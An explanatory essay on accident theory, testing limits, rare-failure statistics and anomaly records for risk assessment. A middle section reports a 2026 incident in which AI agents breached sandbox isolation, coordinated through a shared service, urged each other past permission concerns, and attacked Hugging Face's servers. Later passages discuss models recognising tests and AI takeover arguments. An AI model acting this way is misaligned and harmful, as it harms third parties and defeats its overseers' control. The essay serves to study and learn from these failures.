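### Organisations that seem to escape

In the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their cases included two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

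According to Williams and Yampolskiy, Weick found that such organisations put safety first, design equipment and procedures carefully, keep backups, train constantly (often in simulations) and limit how much they learn by trial and error. These organisations answer Perrow's dilemma by setting goals and habits centrally and leaving decisions to people on the spot who share those goals. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned this research into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

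Marais doubts that these cases refute Perrow. She argues that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it does harm. An aircraft carrier can delay or divert its planes, at least in peacetime, which is when the researchers visited. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". A system that its staff understand so well is not interactively complex in Perrow's sense. But this argument is weaker for Diablo Canyon, since Perrow put nuclear plants among the most complex and tightly coupled systems.

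A new project seldom has that kind of knowledge, so its managers can't assume that good habits alone will give it a carrier's safety record. Good habits can also wear away. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two schools by looking at how organisations change over time. A well-run organisation starts with procedures that work. Over the years its people find quicker ways of doing things, and each unit drifts from the written rules in its own way. This does little harm until an emergency forces the units to work closely together and their ways of working are no longer compatible.

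The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better, although the lack of any accidental nuclear explosion had seemed to support the high-reliability school. One close call involved the bomber that the Air Force kept flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the station was still there if contact with it failed. In 1968 such a bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Had it destroyed the station, the loss of contact might have looked like a Soviet attack, which was the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

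### Can anyone measure it?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, complained in 1999 that Perrow had not defined complexity and coupling well enough for anyone to measure them. This is a serious problem for an assessor because two careful people could put the same plant in different corners of the chart, and either could explain any accident afterwards by saying that the plant was more complex than it looked. People in some fields have since built their own measures, such as David Bearden's complexity index for spacecraft.

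The theory's claim that an accident must eventually happen is also nearly impossible to test because, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, a long record without a normal accident never rules out a future one. Researchers can still test whether complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others, as long as someone rates the systems' complexity and coupling before looking at their accident records.

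Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can happen when no component has failed, and has based a method of hazard analysis on this view. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply her view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They write that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts work together and cannot be found by examining them one at a time. The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter fits this description, since each team's work was correct in its own units.

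Leveson's approach is more hopeful than Perrow's. Marais, whose thesis Leveson supervised, thinks Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered mainly one remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify a design, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. They don't always need to foresee the cause of an accident to protect people from it. For example, lifeboats are useful whatever causes a ship to sink.

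Kroll and colleagues raise another objection. They argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were mostly known beforehand, and that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. They call it a misconception that such disasters come from interactions nobody could have foreseen. But like Judge and colleagues, they work backwards from disasters.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

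Before 2026, discussions of normal accidents in AI were mostly warnings. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy applied Perrow's theory to AI systems, which they considered already highly complex and becoming more so. Language models lacked tight coupling while people used them mainly for conversation, but coupling increased as developers connected them to other software.

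In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The models ran as agents, meaning each carried out a long series of actions on a computer without a person directing every step. Each agent had its own sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be sealed off from the other agents and the internet.

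METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents from 8 July. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack, which nobody had ordered, on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

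METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, received about 1,300 transcripts, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators write that they note every removal that was important to their conclusions.

### The connections that the test had assumed away

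OpenAI's plan relied on the agents being separate. But each sandbox could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and many of the workloads logged in to it with the same credential. As METR understands it, the service's makers had not designed it to hide one user's activity from another. A diagram of the test would have shown 1,200 agents, each connected only to the package service, but all 719,400 pairs of agents could communicate through that service.

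Other things that seemed separate were connected too.

| Supposedly separate | What connected them |
|---|---|
| One agent and another | A shared package service, often with a shared credential |
| The agents and the internet | The same service, which was online so that it could fetch packages |
| Training and testing | Behaviour that the main model had learned in training, when agents had already used the service to exchange messages |
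| Faulty tasks and security | Agents that rarely gave up, and so looked for other ways to pass |

The evidence for the last row is fairly strong. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. A few impossible questions would normally make a test slightly less accurate, but here the unsolved tasks gave hundreds of persistent agents a reason to look for a way round the test.

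The test also had an unexpected connection to the published paper about it. Some agents read the paper and concluded that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved any score.

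OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July should have been told about the board and why it mattered, but they did not know about it or understand its importance. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but the tests resumed on 7 July and the agents had built another by the next day.

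### What groups of agents do that single agents do not

Testing one agent at a time would have missed much of this. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents collected information for the others at the risk of failing their own tasks. Agents also took on goals from one another. OpenAI gives an example in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without permission, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

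The group was not well run, though, and agents got in one another's way. One complained that another agent's traffic was blocking its queue and that the other agent had ignored requests to stop. Conflict between programs is not new. Williams and Yampolskiy mention automated Wikipedia editors that kept making competing edits.

OpenAI attributes the communication partly to training. It teaches some models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the models extended this habit to situations without the tool. In one training run for the main model, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI found this after the incident by searching old records with monitors it had improved for the purpose, so a search before the incident with the older monitors might have found less.

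AI agents also differ from the parts that Perrow studied in that a stuck agent may try one route after another, which makes the pairwise count more worrying. Most pairs of parts in a plant never interact, because no ordinary fault happens to connect them. If 1,200 agents each make 20 attempts to get through a barrier, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one agent succeeds is about 91 per cent. That agent can then tell the rest. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), by a reliability specialist, draws the lesson that agents can behave in ways that people would never have expected. An assessor should therefore treat a shared service as a connection between all its users until somebody has tried hard to use it as one and failed.

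### Was it a normal accident?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term to the incident and argues that he overlooked how much a society can learn from such failures. In *Downwind of the Labs*, Mogull (2026) likewise thinks the incident resembles an industrial accident more than the usual computer security disaster.

The system certainly had interactive complexity, but the case for tight coupling is weaker. The agents posted about ten messages and files a minute on average, more than a person could follow, but people had weeks to act. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test that was using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious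 activity until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

This history fits Kroll and colleagues' account better than Perrow's. The people involved had time to intervene, and some had seen the hazard, but those who could have stopped the tests did not know what it meant.

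OpenAI has since loosened the coupling by removing the package service from this research environment and putting two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work. It is also extending an automated monitor to every workload where a model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it already understood the incident. The monitor is also a new component connected to many others, so, given the Fermi reactor accident, an assessor should ask what would happen if it went wrong.

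## Asking whether failures will show while they can still be corrected

Engineers seldom get a design right at first. They build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again, so a design with many early flaws can still end up reliable. An unexpected failure in such a project usually does limited harm, because it appears in a test or a small early version and the team can add it to the list of known risks. An assessor should therefore ask which failures might not appear until it is too late to correct them.

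### What blocks trial and error

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) collects reasons why trial and error might not work for AI. Most of them apply to other projects too.

Some failures cannot be undone. Wentworth's example is an AI whose abilities jump so suddenly that its design has to be right the first time. A real case is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years and could receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tells this story in *Irretrievability* (2026) because the engineers had planned for repairs after launch, but the fault disabled the means of repair. If a team says it can always send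 a patch, an assessor should ask what happens if the patch breaks the update system.

Tests may also fail to reproduce the real setting. NASA's Mars Observer stopped transmitting 330 days into its flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines while the probe was weightless, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a centrifuge and a vacuum chamber, but they can't keep it weightless for eleven months on Earth.

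A process meant to remove problems can hide them instead. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, has the same flaw. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers they approve of. This removes the faults that people notice and favours the ones they overlook. OpenAI's flattering GPT‑4o update partly fits this account because early users seemed to like it, though people soon noticed the flattery.

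Finally, people may not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly, and publishes the plans without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Further tests of how well it generates power would not prompt that question. Asking an expert helps only if the person asking can tell a good expert from a bad one. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says the enemy is performing a ritual to see distant places, the lord has no easy way to find out who is right.

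### The case of leaded petrol

Most of these examples are invented, but Wentworth also uses the historical case of leaded petrol. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it made engines run more smoothly. He argues that the harm was not obvious, and that only a decades-long test covering a large population could have revealed it.

The history supports his point about timing. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the concentrated additive, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate. The committee examined drivers and garage workers for some months and found no good grounds for a ban. A study that short could not have detected slow damage to children who breathed exhaust fumes as they grew up.

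The claim that the harm was not obvious is weaker, because the risk was known but underappreciated. Physicians had long known that lead was a poison, and some publicly opposed the additive in the 1920s. Many countries also kept selling leaded petrol for years after the evidence against it was strong, so slow feedback explains only part of the delay. When harm would take decades to appear, an assessor should give more weight to what people already know about the ingredients, because no test will settle the matter in time.

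### What clean tests prove

Suppose a project has none of these problems and its tests all succeed. How much that proves depends on how many tests there were. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

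(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the team would need about three million clean trials. The shortcut is too inaccurate for a handful of trials, so the team has to solve the equation exactly. Many large projects can't run even three trials, and three successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 63 per cent.

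The bound is the highest failure rate that the tests don't rule out, and a team with other evidence may reasonably expect a lower one. But the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and the bound may be too low if they aren't or don't. If 300 test questions are rewordings of the same ten, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and the bound for ten clean trials is 26 per cent.

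### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

A developer can't run millions of tests for every kind of misbehaviour, so some researchers have tried to predict rare failures from small tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they mainly used its models.

Jones and colleagues got more information from each question than an ordinary test, which records only whether the model gave a harmful answer. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer, which is often above zero even for questions the model nearly always refuses. They then examined how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of questions increases, using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a set. Engineers also use it to estimate the worst flood in a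 century.

They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. If the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the points lie roughly on a straight line, which they can extend to much rarer questions.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has halved. On the straight-line assumption, it halves again each time the number of questions grows tenfold, so the worst of 10,000 questions has a chance of about 3 per cent and the worst of 100,000 about 18 per cent. A test of 1,000 questions would probably produce no harmful answer, but 100,000 questions from the public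 would probably produce at least one.

Jones and colleagues checked the method on questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

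They also forecast how often models answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when the model had never preferred the bad option in the small test. Those are the cases where a developer would most need the forecast.

The largest sets of questions they made forecasts for were roughly a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the method to work at larger scales too, but popular chatbots answer billions of questions, and nobody can easily check a forecast for that many. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail. A developer also has to choose a kind of misbehaviour before measuring its probability, so the method can't help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

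### Tests that a model can recognise

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only when tested, so its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell the difference. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the people in the comparison scored 92 per cent.

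A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in one, but if it does, running more tests of the same kind will not help. A thousand trials without a failure would be strong evidence that failures are rare in tests, but they could still be common in use. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when even a thief would probably return the ten dollars.

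### The argument from space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that aligning a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, will involve nearly all of these difficulties at once. Chapter 10 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), *A Cursed Problem*, compares this task with three fields in which engineers often fail. Kraus (2025) summarises the comparison in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

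| Field | What makes it hard | The claimed parallel in superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Space probes | Many defects appear only after launch, when nobody can reach the probe | Dangerous behaviour may appear only after the system has done great damage |
| Nuclear reactors | The reaction can grow faster than people can respond, and the margin for error is narrow | A small change may let the system escape control quickly |
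| Computer security | An intelligent attacker looks for the rare case that the defenders missed | The attacker may be the system itself |

Simple arithmetic shows how narrow a reactor's margin can be. Suppose each generation of neutrons lasts a thousandth of a second and is 1 per cent larger than the one before. After one second the reaction is about 21,000 times as strong. If each generation is 1 per cent smaller, the reaction has almost died out by then. (Operators can control real reactors because a small share of the neutrons appears seconds later, which slows the growth as long as the excess is small enough.)

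The three comparisons share a claim about timing. Adler, in a review also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the book's statement that the central difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so developers can test their methods safely. After it, the AI could succeed if it tried, so the methods have to work the first time. Developers can only test before the gap, on systems that lack the capabilities that make later ones dangerous.

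According to Adler, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve the problem by trial and error, like other scientific problems, if failed attempts were survivable. Yudkowsky made a similar point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he wrote that he did not consider any of the difficulties impossible for human science if people had a hundred years. He and Soares doubt that anyone can solve the problem at today's level of understanding without the chance to fail and try again.

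### Replies to the argument

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts that the first attempt that could kill everyone has to succeed, but he denies that this means nothing can be learned beforehand. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, he accuses Yudkowsky of often blurring the two claims. In the same discussion, Sam Marks adds that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would let developers study the problem. Yudkowsky answers that people will learn something, as NASA did from the probes before Mars Observer, but not enough.

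This makes the question one of degree rather than yes or no. A commenter in the same discussion suggests that the less an attempt resembles all the previous ones combined, the more it counts as a first attempt. Marks thinks that work on weaker systems can substantially change the chance of catastrophe, and that Yudkowsky has not explained why it would help so little. Chen and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to forecast misbehaviour in stronger models, but these results don't settle the disagreement because none of those models was a superintelligence.

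Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a sharp gap between systems weak enough to study and the first ones that could kill everyone. If abilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer. His argument depends on that gradual growth, and even small steps could eventually lead to a system that nobody can correct, just as Mars Observer's continuous journey took it beyond the reach of repair.

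Others dispute that having a single chance makes failure likely. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that the first sip from a new bottle of water also allows no second chance if the water is poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in similar enough but less dangerous settings. Yudkowsky's example of a single chance is France in 1940, which relied on the forts of the Maginot Line and fell when Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest. A commenter replied that Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked. Yudkowsky answers the Moon landing example in his essay, but not the German one. He argues that engineers who succeed at such projects choose ones whose basic science they already understand, and that nobody understands the inside of an AI model nearly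 as well as NASA understood space.

The reviewers disagree about the comparisons with other fields. Kraus warns that they can mislead, especially for a technology without a clear precedent. He notes that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while the precursors of superintelligence have so far mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. Adler thinks the comparisons make the problem look too easy. A space agency that loses a probe can pay for another, and physicists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs away, but nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes extremely dangerous.

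Carlsmith also questions whether any single AI has to become powerful enough to defeat humanity, since people, institutions and other technology could stay strong enough relative to each system to prevent this. He thinks this is worth working towards, but harder to achieve against a group of AI systems that could act together, partly because people may need some AI systems to restrain others. Adler objects that such safeguards would themselves have to work the first time, though he is torn about this and thinks they should add some protection.

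Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, makes a smaller claim. He agrees with Wentworth that a careful laboratory which tried to reach a safe superintelligence step by step would probably fail, but he doesn't think anyone can know that it would. He groups the obstacles into three and guesses that a jump in abilities would bring disaster with a probability of 25 per cent, deception with 50 per cent, and confusion about the goal with 70 per cent. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

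0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.11, or about 1 in 9.

If the three tended to occur in the same projects, the chance of success would be higher, up to 30 per cent. Wentworth replied that when people measure something easy in place of something hard, they usually misunderstand how the two are related. A model that has learned to give honest-looking answers may not reason honestly. Harms thinks such answers are still some evidence of honest reasoning, though weak. The numbers are guesses, but they show that someone can accept most of Wentworth's worries without thinking failure certain.

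### Feedback in the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some support to both sides. The attack was survivable and OpenAI corrected the weakness afterwards, so trial and error worked, although Hugging Face was harmed. Trial and error had worked badly before the attack. About six weeks went by after staff first saw the agents' message board, and none of Wentworth's obstacles explains the delay, since the problem was visible and OpenAI could still have corrected it.

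The case is weaker evidence about the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, because these agents left records and could not prevent OpenAI from changing its tests. People also noticed this incident, whereas a list of corrected failures leaves out those nobody notices and so makes feedback look better than it is.

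## Reading the project's own record of surprises

A project builds up a record of faults, anomalies and near misses. A long record is hard to interpret because it may mean either that the team has found most of the flaws or that the project has so many that the team keeps running into them.

Software studies disagree on whether modules with many faults before release also have many afterward. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes two successive releases of a major system in which almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later gave almost no trouble in use. Biyani and Santhanam studied four releases of another product and found that modules with more faults during development also had more in the field. A module can have many recorded faults because its programmers were careless or because its testers were thorough, and an assessor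 can't tell which from the total.

It helps to check whether new kinds of problem keep appearing. Suppose two projects have each logged 40 anomalies. A sticking valve caused 30 of them on the first project, while almost every anomaly on the second was of a kind nobody there had seen before. Repairing the valve would address most of the first project's anomalies, but the second team has little reason to expect its next anomaly to be familiar.

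### The Good-Turing estimate

The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to put a number on this during the Second World War, while they were breaking German naval codes. They wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a key they had already met. Good published the method in 1953, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate. Applied to a project's log, it gives

chance that the next anomaly is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all anomalies seen.

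Suppose the log has 40 anomalies, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind. Only those 12 would have been a new kind if logged last. If the entries came in random order, each of the 40 was equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last one was a new kind is 12/40, or 0.30. The chance that the next anomaly will be a new kind should be about the same.

If a kind makes up a share p of all anomalies, the chance of seeing it exactly once among n anomalies is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that an anomaly belongs to a kind missing from the n − 1 others. The analyst doesn't need to know p for any kind, or how many kinds exist.

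Now suppose that only 3 kinds appear exactly once in a later stretch of 40 anomalies. The estimated chance that the next anomaly is of a kind new to that stretch falls to 3/40, or 0.075. The chance that it is new to the whole project is lower, because some kinds missing from that stretch will be in the earlier log. The team should therefore expect fewer than one in thirteen of the next anomalies to be of a kind it has never met, compared with almost one in three after the first 40.

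With so few entries, the estimate is rough. If the next three anomalies in the first log repeated three of the twelve rare kinds, the estimate would drop from 0.30 to 9/43, about 0.21. The estimate is also a probability per anomaly, so an assessor needs to know how often anomalies occur. A project with 10 anomalies a month and an estimate of 0.30 will have about three new kinds a month, as will a project with 40 a month and an estimate of 0.075.

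A record can contain evidence about things missing from it. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces the idea to R. A. Fisher and his co-authors, who used counts of rarely seen species to estimate how much of an animal population they had missed. If many species have turned up only once, the collector barely caught them and has probably narrowly missed many others. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, checks the method on a much simplified simulation of the wartime codes. After 2,000 simulated messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new key was 40.1 per cent. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2 per cent used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

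### Estimating what software tests have missed

Marcel Böhme brought the method into software testing. Testers often use a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any crashes it. If nothing crashes after a day, the tester has to decide whether to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each route an input can take through the program as a species and counts the routes that only one input has taken.

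His main example is a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 routes had turned up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new route was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs and only 95 routes had turned up exactly once, so the chance was about 0.8 in a million. If the fuzzer's companion tool can recognise a security flaw when an input triggers one, the chance of finding a new flaw is no higher than the chance of finding a new route.

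A tester without the estimate would probably have looked at how long ago the last new route appeared. Between 12 and 24 hours, discoveries slowed almost tenfold, but the time since the last one fell from about 18 minutes to 31 seconds, which would have suggested that they were speeding up. The date of the most recent surprise is just as poor a guide on other projects, because a team that has gone six weeks without one may have been lucky.

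Böhme's estimate covers only the inputs that the fuzzer can produce from the files it starts with. If the fuzzer never produces a certain type of file, a flaw in how the program handles that type will not affect the count. Likewise, a log of anomalies from a bridge's construction does not show how the bridge will behave in a storm.

### What makes the estimate wrong

The method assumes that each anomaly is an independent draw from a fixed mixture of kinds. Real projects violate this assumption in several ways, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

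| What happens | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The search learns from what it finds and reaches places it could not reach before | Too low |
| One fault produces many new entries at once | Too high |
| Staff stop logging familiar anomalies | Too high, because repeats go missing |
| Staff file new problems under old names | Too low |
| The design or the way people use it changes | Describes a system that no longer exists |

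Software researchers have measured the first two errors. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and build further inputs from them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises as they run. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that standard estimates of the remaining risk are substantially too low for such fuzzers. A tester who relied on these estimates might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the reported level of risk.

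*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes the opposite error. In its invented example, the 100th run enters a new part of the program and reaches about 1,000 pieces of code for the first time. The simple formula then gives 1,021/100, or more than 10, which is impossible for a probability. The paper instead counts the runs that contain something seen only once. There are three, so the estimate becomes 0.03. In the paper's tests on real programs, a tester using the simple formula would have wasted seven times as much time before deciding to stop. The equivalent on an engineering project is to trace entries to their causes before counting them. If one loose connector set off nine different alarms in an afternoon, it should count as one anomaly.

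The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply the method to software that recognises people's activities from wearable sensors. One set of recordings contained 14 kinds when divided only by activity, 44 when the tilt of the sensor was added, and 78 when the intensity of movement was added too. With the same recordings spread across more kinds, the share of poorly covered situations rose. With still finer divisions, about 95 per cent of use fell in situations with fewer than five examples. A project manager who wanted a reassuring figure could instead use broad kinds such as "electrical" or "mechanical". The assessor should therefore fix the kinds before counting and use the same ones for each period, which makes the trend more informative than any single period's figure.

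### Do past surprises justify expecting more?

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin consider a more basic question in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012), whether a person can reasonably believe that there are possibilities they haven't thought of. They show that the standard logical models of belief don't allow this. In those models, a person believes whatever is true in every course of events they consider possible. If they have never thought of a possibility, it is absent from their picture of the world, and nothing is missing within that picture, so they can't believe that something is missing.

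Grant and Quiggin think people can conclude by induction that there are things they haven't considered. Everyone has repeatedly become aware of such things in the past, so they can reasonably expect to do so again. They can also see that other people are unaware of things, and have no good reason to think they are an exception. Grant and Quiggin argue that it can therefore be sensible to follow a rule against certain actions when past experience suggests those actions will have unforeseen consequences.

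One objection is that this argument applies to every project. Everybody has been surprised before, so it gives as much reason to expect surprises from a garden shed as from a reactor, and it doesn't help an assessor tell which is worse. The argument is also hard to refute from experience, because a year without surprises doesn't show that nothing is left to discover.

A second objection is that finding a flaw can be a reason to expect fewer in the future. If a box of 100 light bulbs contains 10 bad ones and an inspector removes each bad one she finds, every discovery makes the next less likely. After finding nine, she would be wrong to expect to keep finding them at the same rate.

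The Good-Turing estimate answers much of the first objection because it gives different projects different figures. The second objection depends on where the surprises come from. Barth, Lilley and colleagues (2020), in *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*, quote a committee that reviewed mistakes made in 1993 or earlier while crews prepared the Space Shuttle for its next flight. Most of the incidents were one of a kind. The committee concluded that they were symptoms of a deeper tendency to error, and that preventing each one from recurring would barely reduce future incidents. On this view, the Shuttle's ground crews were more like a factory that kept producing bad bulbs than like the box of bulbs. An assessor can ask what the team did after each surprise. The record is still a fair guide to the future if the team only replaced the broken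 part, but the older entries should count for less if it changed the process that had let the fault through.

### Precursors and the Shuttle's O-rings

The Good-Turing estimate ignores severity, so a flickering lamp and a cracked hull each count as one kind of anomaly. When a familiar anomaly recurs, the estimated chance that the next one will be of a new kind goes down. But some familiar anomalies are precursors, which share part of their mechanism with a possible later accident. Such precursors occurred for years before the loss of Challenger in 1986.

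The Shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. The designers intended that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them, and they found similar damage after several later flights. Engineers then tested how deeply they could cut a ring before it stopped sealing. The seal failed only when the cut was about three times as deep as the erosion they had seen, and they called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning because any erosion meant that something was happening that the engineers had not understood, and it might be worse next time.

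The problem got worse in 1985. In January, after unusually cold weather, soot got past the main ring in two joints. In April, gas burned through the main ring in another joint and damaged the backup behind it. NASA made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived it for each flight that followed. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against launching Challenger the next morning because of the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died.

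The record contained better evidence than the people in that discussion used. They compared the temperatures of only the flights that had damaged rings, and found damage on both warm and cold days. The commission added the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights whose joints were at 66 degrees Fahrenheit (19 °C) or warmer, and on all 4 flights whose joints were at 63 degrees (17 °C) or colder. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the commission chose the dividing temperature after seeing the results. Such a pattern can't be seen in a log that records only anomalies, so an assessor should ask for the uneventful runs as well.

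### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the history of these decisions and described a process she called the normalisation of deviance. A group sees something that departs from its own standards, examines it, finds a reason to accept it, and continues. When it happens again, the earlier acceptance serves as a precedent. After several rounds the group regards the anomaly as normal, though nobody decided to lower the standard that far.

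Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had largely followed the safety rules, although many people assumed they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. The managers held the reviews, filled in the forms and recorded their reasons. An assessor who checks only whether a team has followed its procedures will therefore miss the problem. It is more useful to find the original requirement, which here was that gas should not damage the rings, and compare it with what the team accepts today.

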